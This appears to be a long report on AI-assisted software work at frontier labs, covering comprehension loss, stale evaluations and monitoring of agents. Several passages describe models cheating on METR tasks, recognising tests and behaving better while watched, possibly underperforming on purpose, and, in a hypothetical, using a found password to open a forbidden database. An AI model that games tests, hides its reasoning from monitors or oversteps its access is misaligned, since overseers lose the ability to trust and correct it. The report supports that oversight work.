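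In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether developers understand code they have just produced with AI. Their 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The researchers varied which task was done under which condition, and in what order. They checked that both of the participant's solutions passed a set of tests, then planted four errors in each. For the third task, they supplied a finished solution with five errors. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to search for errors.

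| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found errors credited to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The estimates in the third row adjust for differences between tasks and participants. Participants understood AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. They had evidently learned something about the code from writing prompts and checking the answers. Even in the unfamiliar code, they found two-thirds of the errors from the text and a short description. This is slight evidence against Naur's strongest claim, although each task involved only a single short function.

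Writing the code took 24 minutes 41 seconds alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with AI, a saving of about ten minutes. After AI-assisted writing, the later search for errors took 30 seconds longer and missed, on average, about a third of an error more out of four. If every later search took the same extra half-minute, the time saved would cover about 20 searches. On small tasks, then, AI assistance saves more than enough time to make up for slower searches, but an overlooked error may do far more harm than the delay.

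About half the participants rated their understanding of the two pieces of code as equal. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how much they checked their work, so they did not spend the time they had saved on extra testing. Ten of them admitted checking the AI's code only superficially.

Participants may have found faults more easily in their own code partly because they remembered the original lines and noticed the alterations. Real faults are often present from the start, and remembering the faulty version does not help a developer find them. The experiment may therefore overstate how much better people are at finding faults in their own code. It also took place within a single session, so it did not test whether the advantage lasts as people forget what they wrote.

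Oertel and colleagues also cite smaller studies that found little difference. Among 21 participants, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major gap in comprehension between those with and without AI. In a study by Qiao and colleagues, 15 participants worked faster on an existing codebase with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but understood it no better. Studies this small can easily miss an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. Even in the study by Alakmeh and colleagues, some participants who relied heavily on AI did well only while they had it.

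### From small tasks to expert teams

None of these experiments resembles work at a frontier AI company, where researchers are more skilled than most of the participants and can choose which code to read closely. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated their own programming skill higher found errors faster. But each extra year of professional programming went with slightly slower searches, so senior staff may not be immune.

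Other differences suggest the real effect could be larger. Oertel's participants used a fairly small chatbot with its reasoning mode switched off. In the researchers' trials, its first attempt at one of the tasks was always wrong. Participants had to think about the code to correct it. A stronger model needs fewer corrections, so its users may learn less, although its code may also be closer to what they expect.

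Coding agents also leave people with less understanding of their code than chatbots do. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, cited by Oertel and colleagues, 54 students built software with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users did substantially worse on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. Size matters too, because a training system, unlike a short function, is too large for one person to keep in mind. Several participants in Oertel and colleagues' study who noticed little difference on the small tasks expected a larger one in bigger projects.

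The experiments suggest that people who delegate the writing of code tend to understand it less, and that passing tests doesn't reveal the loss. Nobody has measured how large the loss is among expert teams that use current agents over many months.

### How an organisation loses knowledge

The greater danger is that nobody on a team knows the answer, because a team can manage when one member doesn't know it but another does. The best source on how this happens is a study by Tavantzis and colleagues of 76 articles, reports and preprints published between February 2025 and September 2026, most of them articles by individual software practitioners.

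Code review used to spread knowledge as well as catch faults. A developer who questioned a colleague's change learned about another part of the system, and the colleague had to explain the change. Practitioners report that review has become a check on generated code, with less discussion of the reasons for a design. The fall in written comments described in the last section fits this account. A team that loses those conversations may end up with fewer people who know each part of the system, even if its defect rate holds steady for a while.

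Organisations can lose the reasons for design decisions when AI agents make them. When a senior engineer leaves, some of their knowledge remains in notes, old messages and colleagues' memories. But when an agent's session ends, any designs it considered and rejected are lost, along with its reasons, unless someone has saved the record. A later agent may then reintroduce a design that an earlier one rejected for good reason.

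New employees learn more slowly when their colleagues can't explain the system either. If a company also hires fewer juniors, or has them direct agents from their first day, it may run short of future experts. Bainbridge made the same point about operators who had never run the plant by hand. The shortage could take years to show, because engineers who already have the skill will still be working.

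Repairs then take longer. One practitioner describes people who didn't know a system spending four hours investigating a fault that someone who knew it could have fixed in ten minutes. Others describe teams that avoid changing parts of a system they no longer trust, or that depend on a small group to handle anything delicate.

These accounts explain how the loss could happen but not how often it does. The researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mostly found people who were already worried. They chose not to report frequencies. Storey co-authored the study, and many of the practitioners were responding to one of her blog posts.

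Organisations outside software have lost knowledge in a similar way. In the 2000s, the US National Nuclear Security Administration wanted to refurbish the ageing W76 warhead and needed a classified material called Fogbank, which it had last made decades before. The US Government Accountability Office reported in March 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers eventually worked out how to make the material again. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original process had relied on an impurity whose importance the original makers had not recognised, and that modern purification removed it.

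A software team is in a better position because its code survives intact and an agent can read all of it. But some of an AI model's behaviour may also depend on a setting or filtering rule that nobody knew mattered, and the code alone won't reveal which one. People who ran the original experiments might remember that results changed when they altered it. If agents ran those experiments and nobody kept or read the records, the company has to find out again.

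### What staff at the AI companies have said

A few employees of frontier companies have described losing touch with their own work. One unnamed Anthropic employee said they had last written code about five months earlier. Another said that on days when everything breaks for reasons they can't work out, they realise they "have no idea" what they've been up to anymore. A third missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of one another, such as help running a script. Claude does these jobs faster, but the requests had also kept people aware of one another's work.

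Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. Bodkin and colleagues quote his remark that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, posting under the pseudonym "roon", who says staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced. He thought people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier.

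These statements are anecdotal. Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, Selsam was arguing that AI development is dangerous, and a social media post may be exaggerated. None of them shows how many colleagues feel the same or whether any fault went unnoticed as a result. They are still useful because they come from people with direct knowledge of the work, and the remarks about confusion do not flatter their employers.

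In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of the steps by which organisations adopt AI and placed Anthropic on step 3, moving towards step 4. Bodkin and colleagues write that people at step 3 intervene only in exceptional cases, and that at step 4 agents start most of the other agents. Neither step includes a check that people understand the results.

Anthropic's own evidence also gives reasons not to be alarmed. Many of its staff think that Claude's code is now roughly as good as human-written code, including in how easily another engineer can understand it and build on it. Agents can also diagnose faults in systems they did not write. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and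 confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. If agents can do this reliably, people may not need to know as much about their systems, but they would need an agent whenever something went wrong.

### Dependence on a model provider

Some practitioners in the study by Tavantzis and colleagues complain that they now need a subscription to an AI company's service to practise a skill that once required only a keyboard and a text editor. A team that relies on such a subscription can lose its agents temporarily, when the service is down, or permanently, when the provider withdraws a model or closes the team's account. The provider can also replace the model with one that behaves differently.

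If the AI service goes down, a team that understands its own system can keep working, though more slowly, but one that doesn't may be unable to fix a serious fault until the service returns. A change of model causes a less visible problem. The new version may interpret the team's standing instructions differently or make different assumptions when a request is vague, and only someone who knows the code will notice when new parts no longer fit the old ones.

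Permanent withdrawal may do limited damage, because the team keeps its code, tests and any saved records, and another company's model can read them. A team with several providers therefore depends more on having some capable model available than on any one company. Switching would be harder if the team had built its tools around one provider, or if the remaining models were much weaker.

Frontier developers supply their own models, so no outside company can cut off their access, but they may have to stop using a model that they find to be unsafe. If that model wrote the code, explains it to staff and repairs it, switching it off removes much of the company's ability to investigate what it did. An older model could help, but it may not be able to analyse the newer one's work. Managers would still have the authority to stop the model, but their control would weaken because stopping it would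 become more disruptive as staff knowledge declined.

Teams could limit their dependence on AI by practising repairs without it, much as they rehearse restoring data from backups. Some practitioners recommend regularly coding without AI for the same reason.

### The comparison with compilers

As the first section described, programming languages let people stop reading machine code without losing control of their software. On an optimistic view, coding agents are the next step, and people will describe what they want in ordinary language and read Python as rarely as they now read machine code.

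Programmers could stop reading machine code because programming languages have precise rules, so someone who understands the source code can predict what the program will do. Programmers also keep the source code and make every change there, then have the compiler produce new machine code.

A request in English doesn't determine the result in this way. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to remove duplicate documents from a training set. The request leaves open whether two nearly identical news reports count as duplicates, which copy to keep, and whether to compare documents across languages. The agent decides, and its decisions appear only in the code. The same request may produce different decisions tomorrow. Teams therefore keep and modify the agent's code, often after discarding the request. Someone who has stopped reading that code has no other precise description of what it does.

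Agents are also far less reliable than compilers. In May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that the company's staff gave it, as judged by another Claude. That rate had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, so it may keep rising. But at 76%, a user still has reason to suspect the agent's work when something goes wrong, whereas a programmer who finds a bug rarely needs to suspect the compiler.

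The comparison with compilers holds best for tasks whose results can be checked precisely and completely. If an agent rewrites a sorting function to run faster, a person can compare its outputs with the old version's on many inputs and measure its speed without knowing how the new version works. Teams could extend this approach by writing exact specifications and treating the code beneath them as replaceable. People would then need to understand the specifications, which would play the role that source code plays for a compiler.

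Tests are less of a substitute for understanding the code in AI research, because researchers often don't know the right answer in advance. A test can confirm that a program for measuring a model's honesty runs without crashing and produces a score between 0 and 100, but not that the score measures honesty. To judge that, someone has to know how the program chose its questions and graded the answers, and those details are in the code.

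When an organisation delegates engineering work to AI agents, it may be left with nobody who knows that work, unless it keeps the agents' records and someone learns from them. Agents may resemble employees more than compilers, since human engineers also misread instructions and the head of a research group doesn't read every line the group writes. But an engineer who wrote a component will usually remember something about it a month later, and can explain it to the head of the group or warn a colleague about a risky change.

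### Documentation and explanations written by AI

One possible remedy is to have AI explain AI-written code. An agent can summarise a codebase in minutes, answer questions at any hour and draw a diagram of how the parts connect. Contractor and Reyes's results suggest that people who use these explanations to learn can benefit. Six of Oertel's participants already used language models to help them understand code.

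A model's explanations are much more reliable about what code does than about why it does it, because the model can read the code and a person can test the answer. If nobody recorded why the data filter discards documents shorter than 200 words, a model can suggest reasons but cannot determine which is correct. One practitioner warns that it may invent a confident answer, which is worse than admitting ignorance. Storey advises teams to record their intent when they make a decision, because they may be unable to recover it later.

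Saving the agents' session records costs little and reduces intent debt, because the reasons an agent gave remain available, although they may not fully explain what it did. But it doesn't reduce cognitive debt until someone reads the records. Storey makes the same point about AI-written documentation in general. A team with hundreds of pages of clear explanation may appear to understand its system when no member has read them, which makes the debt harder for managers to detect.

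Most of the remedies that practitioners propose require people to do some of the thinking themselves. Some write down their own solution before asking an AI. Others refuse to merge code that its author can't explain, or set up an agent to quiz the author and block the change until the answers are good enough. Storey suggests walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write. She also suggests having an agent rebuild a feature with a different design, so that the team can learn by comparing the two. These practices use up some of the time that agents save, and nobody has yet measured how well they work in software teams.

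Memory research gives some reason to expect developers to know less about code they leave to AI agents. In three experiments with 172 participants each, Grinschgl and colleagues let people store information outside their heads while they worked. This improved their performance at the time but hurt their results on an unexpected memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people had to rely on the outside store but knew about the test in advance. Developers who expect questions about an agent's code may likewise learn more of it while they work, though remembering information in a laboratory is much easier than understanding a system that trains AI models.

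## Why assessments of fast-changing systems go out of date

As people learn less about a model from building it, they depend more on evaluations of the finished model. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A thorough one can take a year to build, and by then developers may be using a much stronger model than the evaluation was designed to test.

### From design to decision

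Assessment designers choose a capability and write tasks that require it. They need some tasks that models can do and some that models can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this mix lets evaluators put both a lower and an upper bound on a model's ability. If models improve quickly, the hard tasks become easy while designers are still writing them.

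People then attempt the tasks, so that evaluators know how long each one takes a human. These human baselines cost more as models improve, because evaluators need harder tasks, which usually take people longer. At an assumed $150 an hour, three attempts at each of 20 eight-hour tasks cost $72,000. If each task took a month of 160 hours, the attempts would cost $1.44 million, and the baselines would take at least a month to collect.

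Running the test also takes time and staff. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that because of limited capacity it may measure a model only some time after its release, or not at all. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the last logged update to the page's data as of 6 October 2026 was from 8 May. METR had since evaluated two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but in separate reports.

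Scoring is quick when a program checks the answers. But a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task, so a person or another model has to read the record of what it did.

Finally, someone compares the result with a threshold and decides whether to release the model or add safeguards. This decision may come too late for the models it concerns. On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreeing with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models.

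### How fast a test ages

METR's best-known measure makes this ageing easy to calculate. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The model itself may finish such a task much faster. If horizons double every *d* months, then over *t* months they grow by

growth factor = 2^(*t*/*d*)

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every seven months. In June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. An online analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

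| Time taken to build the test | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 10.8 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 22.6 | 35.3 |

Suppose the best model has a one-hour horizon when a team starts building a test with tasks of up to eight hours. If the horizon doubles every four months and the test takes a year to build, new models will complete half of the longest tasks on the day the test is ready.

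The calculation assumes that the trend holds throughout, that the new test contains the same kind of work as the tests behind the trend, and that its designers set its difficulty for the models they have when they begin. They can instead write tasks that are far too hard for current models, but then they have to guess the rate of progress. A team that prepares for eightfold growth and gets 3.3-fold growth has spent much of its budget on tasks that most models still fail, and those tasks won't show differences between the models for some months.

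### METR's time horizons

To estimate a horizon, METR gives a model a set of mostly software tasks and records its average success rate on each. It then fits a logistic curve, which describes how success falls as tasks get longer, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, sets out. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* determines how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. Metavert lists these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

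| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR has few tasks long enough to test it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and even the expanded set was nearly saturated by February. The two values for Opus 4.6 imply a shallow curve, with a *k* of about 0.6. On that curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon passes about 56% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 24-hour horizon passes about 66%. In a set of 20 such tasks, the model with the longer horizon would pass about two more, a difference that could easily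 arise by chance. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has publicly stressed how noisy the measurement is.

METR reported only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This is a lower bound on what the model can do. An upper bound often matters more for safety decisions, because the developer wants to know what the model still can't do.

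The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks this concern is overdone. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that Mythos exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right that 50% is a poor standard for work that nobody will check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's horizon at about four hours for an 80% success rate. But higher success rates are harder to measure. At 95%, a few faulty tasks are enough to make a perfect model fail, and evaluators need many more attempts to tell 95% from 90%.

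METR's time-horizon estimates also change when it changes the tasks. When it moved to a larger set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although none of the models had changed. A developer that had tied a safeguard to a five-hour horizon could have found Opus 4.5 just below the threshold before the change and just above it afterwards. Evaluators who replace a test therefore need to run older models on the new one to keep the results comparable.

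Evaluators also have to decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI reviewer that read the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and cautioned that the figures were not robust. In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts, a model succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if those attempts are left out. Counting cheating as failure gives the best estimate of useful work, but it may understate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly.

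Longer tasks would not fix every problem with METR's measurements. Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR's human baselines come from a small, unrepresentative group. METR acknowledges that a program can score every task, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few penalize a single mistake. Real research involves much more work that a program can't score, more collaboration, and more situations where a single mistake matters. A horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that a company can let a model do two days of a researcher's work unsupervised.

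### Tests that run out and tests that are wrong

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. It can still identify a weak model, but it can't show how far the strong models' abilities exceed what it measures.

Assessments can go out of date years earlier than expected. A test suite called Think Fast measures how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its creators forecast that the time horizon for such work could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about half an hour by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range from eight minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra came close to saturating the suite.

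Developers' own tests of AI research ability have also gone out of date. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. It could no longer point to research tasks that its models failed and had to rely more on indirect evidence, such as staff surveys and the pace of its own progress.

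Some tests turn out to contain many faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from real software projects, was long a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved everything correctly could score as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

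Faults in a test matter more as models improve. When a model fails 70% of a test, most of its failures reflect what it can't do. As its score approaches the maximum, a growing share of its failures comes from errors in the test, and evaluators may mistake a score that has stopped rising for a limit on the model's ability.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It has little effect on tests of ability if the model still tries its best, but a model might underperform on purpose. It is a larger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave. METR writes that AI systems typically know when they are being tested, can choose to behave better during the test, and do so.

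Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations that give it an opportunity, but never when it recognises a test. Then

rate seen in the test = real rate × share of tests it fails to recognise

If the model recognises 90% of tests, evaluators see misbehaviour in 1% of cases, and if its successor recognises 99%, they see it in 0.1%. The successor looks ten times safer even though it behaves just as badly in real use. Evaluators who repeat the same test on each new model could therefore record a steady improvement in safety when the models are only getting better at recognising the test.

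METR is considering highly realistic simulations but doubts they will be feasible. It is also exploring ways to look for signs of test awareness, using probes of a model's internal activity and automated searches of its written reasoning. METR used this kind of search on GPT-5 to help establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Astra's result on Think Fast is a reason to put less trust in monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A model that can solve a problem that takes a person half an hour, without writing anything down, may also be able to work out that it is being tested without writing that down. Nobody has shown that Astra does this, and the suite's tasks are puzzles and reasoning problems, not attempts to detect a test. But if Astra's written reasoning never mentions a test, that is weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed one than it would be for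 an older model that had to write out its reasoning. Evaluators would have to find the limits of monitoring written reasoning again for each generation of models.

### Asking staff and timing developers

As developers run out of useful tests of ability, they turn to measuring more directly how much AI speeds up their own research. The easiest method is to ask the researchers, as Anthropic did in the March 2026 poll, in which the median reported gain was fourfold. By October, according to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier.

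METR's own survey of 349 technical workers gives much lower figures. The median respondent reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, and METR suspects that even this is too high. The two surveys had different respondents, and METR's was about the value of work while the other was about output.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards the October answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered quickly, and when individuals work faster, the whole company does not speed up by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised the survey behind an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

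Controlled trials are in principle more reliable than self-reports. In its first trial, published in 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. This result is a strong reason to distrust self-reports, but it only covers AI tools from early 2025.

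METR's follow-up suggests that more recent models do speed developers up substantially. But in February 2026, METR declared the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they didn't want to do work by hand that they expected AI to help with. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured their output.

Withholding such tasks can make a trial greatly underestimate the time AI saves. If AI halves the time for five of ten two-hour tasks and leaves the other five unchanged, total time falls from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If developers withhold four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers six tasks, and total time falls only from 12 hours to 11, a saving of about 8%. The better the tools become, the more work developers want to keep out of the trial, so it underestimates strong tools the most.

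### The threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version that took effect in July 2026 sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to AI research. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects capabilities advancing that fast, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that Anthropic has planned to have stronger protection against model theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time it meets the threshold.

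In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It concluded that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

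The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. Outsiders therefore learned very little from an official answer of "no" and would have learned more from "about two".

The measured acceleration also depends on the earlier rate used for comparison. If an index of capabilities now rises by 20 points a year, progress is twice as fast as before if the earlier rate was 10 points, but only 1.6 times as fast if it was 12.5. According to Infobae, METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

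Estimates of the speed-up rose quickly in the autumn. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report released with the model) gave a figure of at least 1.5 times in late September. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's November assessment reached 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who test only public models will tend to notice an acceleration late. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, five days after METR published.

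### Is AI research accelerating?

METR's November assessment is the most detailed evidence that AI progress is accelerating, at least at one company. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

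Other analyses of the same scores estimate the acceleration at between 1.1 and 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

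Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let *c* and *a* be the old contributions of compute and algorithms. Doubling the total requires a new contribution from algorithms of 2(*c* + *a*) − *c*, which is 2*a* + *c*. Algorithmic progress must therefore speed up by

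2 + *c*/*a*

This figure is 2.5 if compute previously contributed half as much as algorithms, and 3 if it contributed equally. These values match Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in progress takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find, which brings her estimate to roughly ten times as much labour. She notes that this fits the 12-fold gain staff reported.

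Cotra's argument depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour matters more, a smaller boost is enough. The match with the staff polls adds little support, because METR considers those answers very weak evidence and Cotra accepts that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The writer Ramez Naam draws a much less dramatic conclusion from records of AI at work inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. Benchmark scores imply task lengths, or horizons, 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because METR bases task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may need only a tenth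 of that. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

This is good evidence against using benchmark horizons to decide how long an agent can work unsupervised. It is weaker evidence about the pace of research. METR found that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people, and an assistant that reliably completes many 15-minute jobs at once could save a research team a lot of work. Researchers may also hand over vaguer and harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold down the success rate for tasks of a given length.

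The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano challenge METR's explanation more directly. In Naam's summary, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Training compute is the only alternative explanation that METR confidently ruled out. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so other researchers can't weigh them against Imas and Garicano's explanation.

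In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged that it was too early to tell, partly because Mythos was a single data point that an unusually large training run might explain. METR has since had access to three newer internal models, which has removed much of that doubt for Anthropic. It is now more likely than not that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has really accelerated. It is still unclear whether the rest of the industry has sped up as much, and whether research judgement is improving as fast as test scores.

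### Keeping tests current

To counter this ageing, evaluators can design tests with no fixed top score, test continuously, or measure real work. For example, METR's open-ended test measures an AI agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

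Such a test can keep distinguishing between models as long as faster training remains possible. But the human baseline is uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. Apparent gains by two models turned out to be random noise, so each result needs careful checking. The trial also covered only one problem and left out the newest generation of models.

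Continuous testing mainly requires skilled labour. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take about 440 person-weeks a year, or roughly ten full-time specialists. Companies of Anthropic's size could easily afford that, but few people have the expertise, and each assessment also takes up the time of the developer's own researchers. Running the same questions more often also makes them more likely to leak into training data.

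Records of real work, such as OpenAI's monthly success rates, should saturate more slowly because staff keep giving the agents harder jobs. For the same reason, a 70% success rate in June and another in October may describe very different work. Only the company holds the full records, and it can change its counting method, as OpenAI did between its September and November updates. METR is exploring automated analysis of agents' transcripts, which would provide more detail but rely on AI to judge how much time AI had saved.

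Developers can also allow for the delay when they set thresholds. METR's assessment of Anthropic's July models came out 113 days after the date it covered. If horizons double every four months, they grow 1.9-fold in that time. A developer whose decisions lag by that long would have to set its threshold at about half the horizon it is worried about, and would sometimes pay for safeguards before it needed them.

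## Monitoring AI systems while they do development work

Monitoring follows a model's actual work so that people can step in when it does something harmful. Its evidence stays current because it covers whatever model the developer is using that day, whereas evaluations test a model under arranged conditions and soon go out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that monitoring would become much more important if AI systems could build their own successors.

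### What monitoring needs

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a data-loading program. The agent finds an employee's password in a shared folder and uses it to open a database it has no permission to read. To catch and stop this, the company needs complete records of the agent's work, a way to interpret them, a rule for raising alerts, someone to judge the alerts, and the power to stop the work.

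If the login is not recorded, the company cannot find it, either that day or in a later investigation. The records are likely to have gaps where an agent leaves its own workspace, because the company may log activity in the workspace but not on the database server. The company also has to store the records where the agent cannot access them, or the agent could delete the evidence.

Monitors also need context to interpret a log. An entry looks the same whether an employee or an AI agent used the employee's password, so a monitor has to know the agent's task and permissions. Otherwise the company stores evidence of a break-in without realising it. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies keep lists of the permissions they give AI systems, and consider this one of the easiest of their proposed measures to start with.

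The alert rule determines which events somebody looks at. A rule that covers only attempts to reach the internet misses the login, while a rule that covers every login produces thousands of alerts and the important one gets lost among them.

A person or another AI system then has to judge each alert. An alert about a break-in on Friday night can't help stop it if nobody reads the alert until Monday, and a reviewer who assumes the agent's login was part of its task will close the alert. The reviewer also needs the authority and the technical means to stop the agent. An engineer who must first wake a director loses time, and one who doesn't know how many copies of the agent are running may stop only some of them.

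The delays add up:

time the agent has = time to raise the alert + time to judge it + time to stop the work

A monitor that raises an alert within a second is therefore of little use if the reviewer takes a day.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. In general,

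share of alerts that are true = *hc* / (*hc* + (*n* − *h*)*f*)

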